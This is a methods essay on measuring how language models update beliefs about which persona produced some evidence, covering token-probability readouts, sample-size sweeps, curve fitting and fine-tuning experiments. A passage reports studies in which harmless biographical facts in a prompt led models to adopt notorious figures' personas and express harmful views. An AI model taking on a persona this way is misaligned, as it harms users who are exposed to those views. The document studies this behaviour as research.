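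However, the first token of a reply may not be the answer. A model may open with "I believe", or use "A" as an article, as in "A possible answer could be C". *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented what instruction-tuned models went on to write. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues fixed much of this by starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:". Across eight models, which were small and are now old, average accuracy rose by 1.8 to 25.9 points, and the probabilities became better calibrated.

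The rotation that Samanta and colleagues use against letter preferences, in which each option takes each letter once, is a simple swap when there are two options. Suppose the model's belief in Tovin is 0.71 and the letter A adds 0.12 to whatever it stands for:

| Assignment | Probability of A | Probability of B | Reading for Tovin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = Tovin, B = Marrel | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
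| A = Marrel, B = Tovin | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

The average in the last column recovers the model's belief. The letter A's average is 0.62, which exceeds 0.50 by the 0.12 bias towards A. With five options, this method takes five queries, whereas testing every possible order would take 120.

If the letter A added 1.5 nats to the log odds instead of a fixed amount to the probability, the two readings would be 0.92 and 0.35. Their average is 0.63, so the model would look conservative when it wasn't. Averaging the log odds and converting back gives 0.71. Swapping the letters doesn't remove a preference for the name Tovin, so a full design also swaps the names between generators and uses all four combinations as prompts for each set of numbers.

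### Subtracting the prior

To measure the prior, the experimenter gives the model the same prompt with no numbers in it. A single wording might bias the answer, so Gupta and colleagues averaged over 50 wordings of their coin prompt. Every model they tested still favoured heads before seeing any flips. If the prompt states the priors, this measurement also tests whether the model's prior matches them.

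Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, define the update a model makes between two hypotheses as

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} - \log\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

Under Bayes' rule, the change in log odds equals the log-likelihood ratio, whatever the prior was. Suppose a model prefers the name Tovin by two to one before it sees any numbers, then updates perfectly on three low ones. Its probability for Tovin rises from 0.67 to 0.83. The final 0.83 looks like overreaction compared with the 0.71 that even priors would give, but the rise of 16 points looks too small compared with the rise of 21 points from 0.50 to 0.71. In log odds, the model moved from 0.69 to 1.59. That is a change of 0.90 nats, or the correct 0.30 for each low number.

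The subtraction also removes any penalty for a longer name, if the penalty is the same in both readings. It can't show whether a name's probability is a good measure of belief. Imran and colleagues used the token probabilities of words as credences, and say it is unclear whether these match the beliefs that guide a model's actions.

### Asking "who are you?"

Token probabilities are not always available, which is why Gupta and colleagues limited their study to open models. If a provider reveals only the few most likely tokens, a persona's name may not be among them. The alternative is to ask the model the question many times and count how often it names each persona.

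In the chatbot experiments with Pangolin, Imran and colleagues filled a conversation with examples of one chatbot's behaviour, as if the model had written them, and then asked a version of "What is your name and how do you behave?" They used 100 different conversations for each number of examples, and took the rate with no examples as the prior. After seeing replies in the style of Axolotl, a chatbot that uses words beginning with vowels, the fine-tuned GPT-4o called itself Axolotl less often than before, even though the fine-tuned models became better at describing the behaviour. Scoring only the names would therefore suggest that the examples had made the model favour Axolotl less.

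A question about identity may also introduce a hypothesis that the experimenter did not intend. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various texts, both in each of 22 roles and as the ordinary Assistant. As a pirate, the model claimed to have written a dragon's text 97 percent of the time, but as a dragon it claimed a pirate's text only 30 percent of the time. For such distinctive roles, the best predictor of the answer was how much easier the text was to predict in that role than as the Assistant. Comparing the role with the text's real author predicted the answer much less well. A model asked whether it is Tovin might therefore be comparing Tovin mainly with the Assistant rather than with Marrel.

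Even when a question is clear, how often a model gives an answer need not match its degree of belief in that answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30, one answer per call. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Base models, which have had no post-training, came closer to the requested rates than their instruction-tuned versions in all three families tested.

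A model that assigns Tovin a probability of 0.71 might likewise answer "Tovin" every time, which is a sensible way to answer a question. But the measured rate of "Tovin" answers would then jump from near 0 to near 100 percent as that probability passed 0.5, making gradual updating look sudden. The sampling temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens appear, has a similar but milder effect. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 0.7 divides the log odds by 0.7 and turns 0.71 into 0.78.

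If the rate does track the belief, it still has sampling error. With a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent answers, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 answers and a true rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so about 95 percent of experiments would find a rate between 40 and 60 percent. Halving the standard error takes 400 answers, and reducing it to one point takes 2,500.

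These errors are large compared with the effect of one number. A second low number should raise the probability of Tovin from 0.57 to 0.65. With 100 answers at each step, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the measured rate would fall about 15 percent of the time even for a perfect Bayesian. More answers to the same prompt reduce this error, but the test still needs fresh draws of numbers.

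As the rate approaches 0 or 100 percent, the error in percentage points shrinks but the error in log odds grows. With 100 answers, the error in log odds is 0.20 nats at a rate of 50 percent and 0.46 nats at 95 percent, which is more than the 0.30 nats that a low number provides. If all 100 answers are "Tovin", the estimated log odds are infinite, although a true rate of 97 percent would produce that result about one time in twenty.

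### Stated percentages and inferred beliefs

Asking the model for a percentage gets a graded answer from a single reply and needs no special access. Some evidence suggests that this works better than counting answers. Jang and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the known survey results for 100 opinion questions. Pooling answers from simulated respondents gave distributions at an average distance of 0.46 from the real ones, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Asking the model directly for the distribution reduced the average distance to 0.22.

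The main drawback of asking for a probability is that it encourages the model to do a textbook calculation. A model that rounds to the nearest five percentage points also has to report 98 percent as 100, which makes the log odds infinite. Asking for odds lets the model make finer distinctions near 0 and 100 percent.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoid treating any one answer as the belief. They asked models for 16 outputs on each of 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. One output was a numerical probability, two were ratings on a five-step scale, and thirteen were yes-or-no decisions, some of them bets at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number $z$, between 0 and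 1, lies behind all 16. For a yes-or-no decision the formula is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted for each question and $\beta$ is positive, so a higher $z$ always makes "yes" more likely. The stated probabilities scatter around $z$ itself.

The test infers $z$ from some of the outputs and checks whether it predicts the others on new cases. It did for highly capable models, ranking pairs of outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. For the best of these models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other outputs combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only on a stronger belief when the decision was framed as a bet.

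The same approach would suit the number task. A model with a belief of 0.71 in Tovin should accept a bet that wins one unit if Tovin is the source and loses two otherwise, since that bet breaks even at 0.67. It should refuse if the possible loss is three units, which breaks even at 0.75. Consistent answers would be evidence that the model has a single belief, but not that the belief is correct. A model that always updated half as far as the evidence warranted could still be consistent. The method also takes the scale of $z$ from the stated probabilities, so any general tendency to state numbers too close to 50 percent would carry over to $z$.

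### Predicting the next number

The last readout in the table never asks about personas. The experimenter shows the model the numbers so far and reads the probabilities it gives to each possible next number. Let $w$ be the belief in Tovin. Tovin produces a low number 90 percent of the time and Marrel two times in three, so

$$P(\text{low}) = 0.9\,w + 0.667\,(1 - w), \qquad w = \frac{P(\text{low}) - 0.667}{0.233}$$

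After three low numbers, $P(\text{low})$ should be 0.83. The prediction rises only from 0.78 to 0.90 as the belief goes from even odds to certainty, so a one-point error in the prediction becomes an error of more than four points in the inferred belief.

A model's bias towards particular numbers could easily cause errors of that size. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97 percent of calls. One correction is to measure the model's predictions when the prompt names only Tovin and when it names only Marrel, and use those figures in place of 0.9 and 0.667. Samanta and colleagues ask for similar conditional predictions in their film task by telling the model the viewer's type.

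A model could also pass this test without inferring a persona. If it only extended the pattern of the earlier numbers, a run of low numbers would raise $P(\text{low})$ in much the same way. A model may also identify the source without using that information in its predictions. In BayesBench, better identification of the viewer type did not reliably lead to better predictions of ratings, so the next-output readout cannot replace asking the model directly about the persona.

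G. applies the same idea to ordinary prose by measuring a model's *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. Llama 3.1 70B answered a question about looking at the stars in the role of a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. G. then fed each answer back to the model, once with the original role in the prompt and once with "You are a helpful assistant". Average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times as high with the assistant prompt as with the original role. The gap had narrowed considerably by token 80, which is what one would expect if the model was shifting its belief from the Assistant to the character. G. calls this Bayesian interpretation speculative.

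Bayes' rule does make a precise prediction here. An ideal predictor's probability for a text $x$ is a weighted sum over personas, so it is at least as large as the term for the true persona $H$, and therefore

$$-\ln P(x) \;\le\; -\ln P(x \mid H) - \ln P(H)$$

Over a whole text, the ideal predictor's total surprise exceeds that of a predictor that knew the persona from the start by at most $-\ln P(H)$. If the pirate has a prior of 1 percent, this limit is 4.6 nats, however long the text. But nobody knows what prior a "helpful assistant" prompt gives to a pirate, so G.'s curves are evidence about the direction of the change but not its size. Copying is again a possible explanation, since a few nautical words make more nautical words likely under any prompt.

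### Models that reason in writing first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes what a readout measures. If the reasoning ends with "so Tovin is more likely, at about 71 percent", the probability of "Tovin" as the next token is close to 1, because the model is repeating a conclusion it has already written. Averaging over many samples of reasoning still gives a probability close to 1 if they all favour Tovin. The stated percentage is a better readout here, but it measures the result of a written calculation, so it is little evidence of whether the model would update without one.

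The reasoning also varies from one attempt to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. With that much variation between pieces of reasoning, 25 answers, five from each of five pieces, give only about as much information as eight independent answers. An experimenter collecting 25 answers should therefore have the model reason afresh for each one.

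The experimenter can measure belief without written reasoning by switching the reasoning off, where possible, or by starting the reply with "The numbers were written by" and reading the probability of each name as the next token. A model trained to reason first may give both names very little probability at that point, and renormalising would then produce a number that looks confident despite being based on so little probability.

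## Varying the number of examples in the prompt

With even priors, the correct probability for Tovin after five low numbers is 0.82. A model that gives 0.82 may be updating correctly, or it may give roughly that answer for any list that looks mostly low. A *sample-size sweep* helps to tell these apart by repeating the test with 0, 1, 2 and more examples in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives a correct probability for each number of examples, and a model is much less likely to match all of them by accident.

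### The shape of exact updating

If the examples are independent and equally informative, each one adds the same amount to the log odds. After $N$ examples,

$$\ln \text{odds}(N) = \ln \text{odds}(0) + N \ln(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

Plotted against $N$, this is a straight line. Converting the log odds to probabilities bends the line into an S-curve, which is flat near 0, steep in the middle and flat again near 1. The full S appears only if the persona starts out improbable. Suppose the prompt gives Tovin, the narrow persona in the softened version, a prior of 0.05, and every number that follows is low:

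| Low numbers seen | Log odds for Tovin | Probability of Tovin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 0.05 |
| 5 | −1.44 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 15 | 1.56 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 3.06 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 4.56 | 0.99 |

The first five numbers raise the probability by 14 points and the next five raise it by 32, although both groups carry the same amount of evidence. Each group of five raises the log odds equally, but someone who saw only the probabilities might think the model had suddenly recognized the pattern.

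Both the log odds and the probability are worth plotting. Departures from exact updating are easier to see in log odds, where they bend or tilt the line. The probability plot shows when a large bend in the log odds comes only from a difference between 0.98 and 0.99.

Real draws from Tovin include some high numbers, which make the line for a single run jagged. Across many runs, the average slope is 0.15 nats per number.

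### Choosing the sizes and drawing the examples

A sweep should start at 0 examples, which measures the prior, and have most of its sizes where the probability is changing. With only 0, 10 and 100 examples, the probability could go from near 0 to near 1 between two neighbouring sizes. A small pilot can help locate the change. If the location is unknown, the sizes can be close together at the start and spread out later. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, used 25 sizes: every number from 0 to 8, then steadily wider gaps up to 128. A wide range also makes it easier to see whether later examples count for less than earlier ones.

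Experimenters can draw new examples for each size or add examples to one growing sequence. Bigelow and colleagues drew 100 new random sequences for each size. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used growing sequences. They took 768 biological hypotheses, such as the claim that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene, and asked models how probable each was after showing them 0, 1, 2 and up to 16 experimental results.

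Growing sequences are much better than fresh ones for measuring the effect of a single example. With draws from Tovin, the eleventh number should add 0.15 nats on average. If the experimenter compares 100 runs of ten numbers with 100 fresh runs of eleven, random variation in the draws alone gives the difference a standard error of 0.21 nats, which is larger than the effect. If the same 100 runs grow from ten numbers to eleven, the standard error falls to about 0.05 nats.

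The drawback is that unlucky early examples affect every later point in the same run. Because the points are not independent, a smooth curve from one growing sequence is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers can address this by growing many separate sequences and treating each as one run. The model should also answer for each number of examples in a separate copy of the prompt, since it might otherwise stay close to its earlier answers.

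If the facts about a person appear in the same order in every run, the curve mixes the effect of the number of facts with the effect of which facts they are. Shuffling the list for each run removes this problem. Numbers that a program draws independently are already in random order, but the experimenter should shuffle a set with fixed counts, such as exactly ten low numbers and two high ones.

Shuffling also averages over any effect of position, though it does not remove it. Igoe and colleagues rearranged fixed sets of evidence and found that models gave extra weight to whatever came first. They measured evidence in *decibans*, another unit of log odds; one deciban is 0.23 nats. In a classifier they trained for the task, this bias was 1.01 decibans, or about three quarters of the evidence in one low number. Letting a model reason in writing reduced the bias by about half a deciban.

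### A formula for the curve

Bigelow and colleagues ran their sweeps on yes-or-no personality questionnaires. Each questionnaire has 1,000 statements, and the model answers whether it would say each one. The prompt contains up to 128 statements with answers that fit one persona, followed by a new statement. The fitting answer is "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model cannot succeed by repeating one word. The five main personas were antisocial or nihilistic characters that ordinary assistants rarely resemble. The researchers mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the work on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B; all three models are similar in size and now old.

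The experiment also varied *activation steering*, in which the researcher adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity to push it towards or away from a persona. A single formula covers both kinds of influence:

$$\ln \text{odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of the steering (zero for an ordinary prompt), and $a$ is how much one unit of steering adds to the log odds. The constant $b$ is the log prior odds for the persona, which is negative if the persona starts out improbable. The strength of the evidence is $\gamma$, which equals the evidence from the first example. The exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly further examples lose value.

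The term $N^{1-\alpha}$ comes from an assumption about how much each example adds. Suppose the $n$th example contributes $A/n^{\alpha}$ to the log odds. If $\alpha$ is 0, every example contributes $A$. Otherwise the contributions shrink, and for large $N$ their sum is approximately

$$\int_0^N \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\,dn = \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

so $\gamma$ stands for $A/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the total evidence grows as the square root of $N$. The first example then supplies as much as the next three together, and as much as the five after those.

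Bigelow and colleagues fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ separately for each model and questionnaire. The formula's predictions had an average correlation with held-out data of 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, though this larger model needed only a few examples to match the persona.

### The crossover point

The persona becomes more probable than its alternatives when the log odds pass zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for $N$ gives the crossover point:

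$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha} = -(a\,m + b), \qquad N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

For an unsteered model with $b = -4$ (a prior of about 2 percent) and $\gamma = 1$, the crossover comes at 4 examples if $\alpha$ is 0. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the exponent $1/(1-\alpha)$ is 2, so the crossover comes at 4², or 16, examples.

| Examples | Log odds, α = 0 | Probability, α = 0 | Log odds, α = 0.5 | Probability, α = 0.5 |
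|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.05 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.99 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 12 | above 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 32 | above 0.99 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 60 | above 0.99 | 4 | 0.98 |

Discounting also makes the crossover more sensitive to the prior. Raising $b$ from −4 to −3 moves the crossover from 4 examples to 3 if $\alpha$ is 0, but from 16 to 9 if $\alpha$ is 0.5. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds has the same effect. The formula's predicted crossovers correlated with the observed ones at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and at 0.91 in Qwen.

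### Why a good fit does not show exact updating

An $\alpha$ above 0 means each example counts for less than independent evidence should. Bigelow and colleagues needed this discount to fit their curves, so a good S-curve fit does not show exact Bayesian updating. Plotted as probabilities, both versions in the table rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. The difference is plain only in log odds, where the version with $\alpha$ at 0.5 bends.

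The correlation of 0.98 is also weaker evidence than it may sound. The held-out data came from steering strengths not used in the fit, but the fit included every prompt length. The test therefore shows that the formula can fill in results for a new steering strength, but it gives little evidence about whether a curve fitted up to 32 examples would predict the result at 128. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so it would still be perfect if a model's probabilities were always half the predicted ones.

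The choice of questionnaires also helped. The researchers picked personas they expected to start improbable and reach nearly 100 percent within 128 examples, since these give a complete curve. For traits the model already favoured, the correlation was 0.87.

More fundamentally, $\gamma$ is a free parameter. The fit estimates the strength of evidence that best matches the model's behaviour, without comparing it with the evidence's actual strength. Nobody could calculate the right value for these questionnaires, because the alternative to the persona is everyone else, and no single rule describes how everyone else would answer.

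This vague alternative can produce an $\alpha$ above 0 even in a perfect Bayesian. Suppose the persona always gives the fitting answer. Among the other possible people, half by prior weight give it 50 percent of the time and the rest give it 90 percent of the time. The first fitting answer adds 0.36 nats to the log odds for the persona. Each fitting answer also shifts belief among the alternatives towards the people who most resemble the persona, and they are harder to rule out. The gain per answer therefore falls to 0.13 nats by the sixth answer and approaches 0.11, so the log odds curve even though each answer is given its full weight as evidence.

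Correlated examples also justify a discount, just as reports from the same source do. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) interpret $\alpha$ as diminishing returns from correlated observations. The number task is more informative because it rules out both reasons for a discount. Marrel has one stated generator and the draws are independent, so for a run of low numbers $\alpha$ should be 0, $\gamma$ should be 0.30, and $b$ should be the log of the stated prior odds. A fitted $\gamma$ of 0.15 with $\alpha$ at 0 would mean that the model gives every number half its proper weight.

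Models can also overvalue evidence. Igoe and colleagues found that their models' updates on biological results were too large on average. One model they had trained for the task over-updated only slightly, but Qwen3-30B, answering without written reasoning, made updates about eight times larger than the results justified.

### Bends that come from averaging or from a ceiling

The method of averaging the runs can create an apparent discount. Bigelow and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over the 100 sequences at each size, then fitted the formula to the averages. The table shows the results of applying the same steps to a perfect Bayesian who starts from even priors and sees real draws from Tovin, including the occasional high number.

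| Draws from Tovin | Average log odds | Average probability | Log odds of the average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 2.99 | 0.87 | 1.87 |
| 40 | 5.99 | 0.95 | 3.05 |

The second column grows linearly, as it should. The last column grows roughly as $N^{0.73}$, so a fit would give an $\alpha$ of about 0.27 even though the observer discounts nothing. The curve bends because a few unlucky runs pull down the average probability, and the other runs can't offset them, since no probability can exceed 1. In the questionnaires every example fits the persona, so there are no contrary draws, but some statements may be much stronger evidence than others. It is safer to convert each run's probability to log odds before averaging.

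A ceiling has a similar effect. If a model never names a persona more than 90 percent of the time, its measured log odds cannot exceed 2.2, however much evidence it sees. Kowalyshyn and colleagues allow for this by adding a floor $p_0$ and a ceiling $q$:

$$P(N) = p_0 + (q - p_0)\,\sigma(b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha})$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that converts log odds to a probability. They used it on a task in which Llama-3.1-8B reads a random walk between words and has to predict a word that could come next. Unknown to the model, the words are arranged either in a ring or in a four-by-four grid. The fitted prior was lower for the grid, which has more connections and takes more information to describe.

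When the fitted curve has a floor and a ceiling, $N^*$ is the point where the rate is halfway between them. If the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 90 percent, the measured rate at $N^*$ is 45 percent, so the rate passes 50 percent at a slightly larger $N$. The two extra parameters make a good fit easier to get, so they are worth adding only if the curve clearly levels off.

Other formulas can fit these curves. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, proposed one with separate terms for the prior, the efficiency of learning and the probability of each example. This formula was about as accurate as existing ones in experiments with GPT-2 models. How closely a formula fits is therefore a poor way to decide which account of the updating is right.

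### Checking that the evidence still counts

Two models can give the same probability and yet respond very differently to new evidence. For example, if a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely beforehand, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a 0.50 probability of heads on the next toss. One more head should raise the first probability to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51.

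Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this to test whether models register the amount of evidence. They gave nine open-weight models a record of coin tosses, added sixteen new tosses, and measured how far the models' estimates moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses the original record counted for. A record of 64 tosses should count for 64, but it counted for between 20 and 53, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the prompt gave only the totals, the same evidence counted for anywhere from 9 to 151. The models came much closer when their written reasoning first stated the counts, with results of 58 to 67 for either format.

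A sweep over the number of examples should present them in the same format at every size. If the prompt lists ten numbers one by one but summarises a hundred, a change in the curve may come from the format rather than the number of examples.

The number task allows a similar check, although the correct behaviour is different. The two generators are fixed, so a given piece of evidence should change the log odds by the same amount however much came before. After ten low numbers, adding a 5 and a 6 should lower the log odds by 2.41 and the probability from 0.95 to 0.64. After twenty low numbers, the same change in log odds should lower the probability only from 0.998 to 0.97. If a model had kept the conclusion "almost certainly Tovin" but not the evidence behind it, its probability might fall by the same amount in both cases.

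### Biographical facts as evidence

Berczi, Kim and colleagues varied the number of facts about a notorious historical figure in the prompt (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, February 2026). The facts were written as short questions and answers about topics such as birthplace, favourite music and daily habits. Each fact was harmless on its own, and none identified the person. The researchers then asked the model for its name, town of birth, year of birth, and mother's and father's names. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, which gave 100 answers for each number of facts, and another model judged whether each answer matched the figure.

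In Llama 3.3 70B, the share of matching answers followed an S-curve that Bigelow and colleagues' formula fitted well. The share crossed 50 percent at about 6 facts and was close to 100 percent by 15. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly but levelled off near 90 percent. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the open models. When the same group (Berczi, Kim and colleagues) later tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Personascope*, its answers barely changed with either 4 or 32 facts.

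A larger study by Kim, Berczi and Ududec covers nine personas and thirteen models. Adoption again followed an S-curve and crossed 50 percent within 3 to 10 facts. On unrelated questions, models given facts about harmful figures expressed harmful views, while models given facts about harmless figures showed almost no misalignment even at full adoption, so the facts did more than make the models generally erratic.

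These crossovers are little evidence of whether the updates had the right size. If $\alpha$ is 0, a crossover at 6 facts means only that $b = -6\gamma$. The model could have started at a million to one against the persona, with each fact multiplying the odds by 10, or at 64 to 1 against, with each fact doubling them. Telling these possibilities apart requires an independent measure of the prior or of the strength of a fact, which counting answers does not provide.

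Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran into this limit in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* when they repeated the sweep on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 historical personas. With no facts in the prompt, none of the 375 answers matched a persona, which is compatible with any rate below about 0.8 percent. Researchers could measure a prior that small from the token probabilities of the names.

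The confidence intervals in the study by Berczi and colleagues also leave out uncertainty from the choice of facts. The study used the *Wilson interval*, which remains sensible near 0 and 100 percent. For example, if all 100 answers match, the interval runs from 96 to 100 percent. But the conversations at each size contained the same facts, so the intervals account for only the randomness in sampling answers. One especially revealing fact could shift the crossover. Counting answers may also have made the curve look steeper than the change in the underlying belief.

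The average adoption across the 15 personas in Sturgeon and colleagues' sweep rose much more slowly:

| Facts in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adoption (%) | 0 | 0.3 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 37 | 47 | 50 |

The average is misleading because it looks like gradual learning that stalls halfway. The more famous figures reached 80 to 100 percent adoption, while the more obscure ones stayed at 0. Five of the personas were types, such as a Renaissance adviser, rather than individuals. An S-curve fitted to the average would not describe any persona in the experiment, so the experimenter should fit each persona separately before averaging.

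Sturgeon and colleagues also controlled for prompt length. Using probes of Llama's internal activity, they measured how much a persona kept the model from representing its period's false beliefs as false, compared with other falsehoods. The effect was 0.88 with facts about the right person, 0.67 with facts about the other personas, and 0.33 with neutral facts of similar length. More than a third of the 0.88 effect therefore did not depend on biographical content. An experiment that varies the number of examples needs a length control like this at each number.

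Berczi and colleagues tried up to 90 examples involving German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, taken from earlier work on fine-tuning, and found essentially no change of persona. They suggest that the persona changes only if the examples point to a coherent character that was well represented in the training text. This fits the difference between famous and obscure figures, but it cannot fully explain the bird names. Fine-tuning on archaic bird names does lead a model to answer like someone living in the 1800s, so the character is available to it. When the list of old names is in a prompt, the more probable explanation may be that the user simply wants old names.

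## Varying the number of fine-tuning rounds

In an *iteration sweep*, the experimenter supplies the evidence through training instead of the prompt. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on a batch of examples, saves the result, fine-tunes the saved model on the next batch, and asks every saved version the same questions. If training worked like Bayesian updating, each batch would move the model's log odds for a persona by the amount of evidence in the batch. The chatbot experiments by Imran and colleagues include such a sweep.

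### Descriptions without demonstrations

The experiments used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, both now old. The three invented chatbots were the German-speaking Pangolin, the vowel-using Axolotl, and Albatross, which always answers with an incorrect "yes" or "no". The researchers wrote five question-answer pairs describing each chatbot, such as one about which chatbot suits users who want German. They used GPT-4o mini to expand each set to 300 pairs, then fine-tuned both models on all 900.

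They also read through the pairs to make sure none contained an example of the behaviour. If the training text had shown Pangolin's name next to German sentences, a model later given German text could produce the name just by continuing that pattern. But the training text only described Pangolin as speaking German, so to name Pangolin after German replies, the model has to connect the replies with the description and the description with the name. It may still do this by loose association rather than by reasoning.

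The control is the same model without the 900 pairs. It did not call itself Pangolin after seeing German. Because it had no exposure to the names, doing so would have meant something was wrong with the question or the scoring. In the sweep, the control also shows how quickly a model learns a behaviour without first being trained on descriptions of it.

The 900 answers were all of similar length, and training on them made the treated models' replies shorter and more uniform. The two models being compared therefore differ in reply style as well as in what they were taught about chatbots. A better control would be trained on 900 pairs in the same style that describe three chatbots with other habits.

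### German replies in the prompt

The first experiment gave the treated models conversations containing one chatbot's replies, with no further training, and then asked for their name and behaviour. With no examples, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49 percent of the time. After one or more German replies, that rose to at least 84 percent, while Axolotl, the next most common of the three names, stayed below 1 percent.

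That is a rise of at least 1.7 nats, which is much too large to be sampling error with 100 conversations per condition. Most of the remaining answers named none of the three chatbots. Pangolin's share, renormalised over the three names, is above 97 percent. This is about right, because neither of the other two would write a whole reply in German. This is the near-deductive case that the forum reader objected to.

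GPT-4o did not identify the other two personas, Albatross and Axolotl, from their behaviour, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. Imran and colleagues suggest that Albatross and Axolotl may have been harder to identify because their names take three tokens, while Pangolin takes two when it follows a space. They point out that this can't be the whole explanation, since the model also described Pangolin's behaviour more often than the other two personas' behaviour.

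A further test in the original forum post, *Cross-context abduction*, suggests another reason. Neither treated model used significantly more words beginning with vowels when told that it was Axolotl. If a model doesn't expect Axolotl to favour such words, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and seeing them gives it little reason to infer Axolotl. GPT-4o mini did tend to answer in German when told that it was Pangolin, but it failed to infer Pangolin from German. Inferring a name by Bayes' rule requires the probability of the behaviour given that name, so the experimenter should first check that each name produces the right behaviour.

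### Seven rounds towards Axolotl

The second experiment used only Axolotl, because its behaviour comes in degrees. The researchers told a model to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions using only words that begin with vowels. It often failed, so they sorted its answers into seven groups by the share of such words, from 30–40 percent to 90–100 percent. Answers in the lowest group are roughly like an ordinary assistant's. They took the 50 longest answers from each group and trained the treated and control models on the groups in order, making one pass through each group and updating the weights after every example.

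The simplest alternative would have been to train each model on the best of its own answers, but this could have taught the treated model to link the name with the behaviour, which the design has to prevent. The post gives the example of an imagined reply that begins "Axolotl responds with vowels" and then uses them. Using another model's answers also gave both models identical training data.

After each round, the researchers asked each model 100 questions and measured the average share of vowel-initial words in its replies. The treated GPT-4o reached 0.50 after four rounds, while the control needed all seven. In GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

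Training on descriptions of a behaviour helped GPT-4o learn it from fewer examples. The descriptions may have raised the prior for "someone who uses vowel-initial words", or 300 sentences about vowels may have made that feature of text easier to learn, with no persona involved. A control trained on text that presented the same habit as a word game, with no chatbot attached, would help to separate these explanations. The rate at which the treated model called itself Axolotl doesn't show which explanation is right, because it peaked early and then mostly fell while the behaviour grew stronger. The post describes the findings as first positive results that still need checks for repeatability.

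The rounds also differ greatly in what they say about Axolotl. Suppose an ordinary assistant begins 35 percent of its words with a vowel and Axolotl begins 90 percent, and treat the words as independent. If a share $f$ of the words in an answer begin with a vowel, the average evidence per word for Axolotl is

$$f \ln\frac{0.90}{0.35} + (1-f)\ln\frac{0.10}{0.65}$$

| Round | Share of vowel-initial words in the training answers | Evidence for Axolotl per word, at the midpoint (nats) |
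|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | −0.89 |
| 2 | 40–50% | −0.60 |
| 3 | 50–60% | −0.32 |
| 4 | 60–70% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 70–80% | 0.24 |
| 6 | 80–90% | 0.52 |
| 7 | 90–100% | 0.80 |

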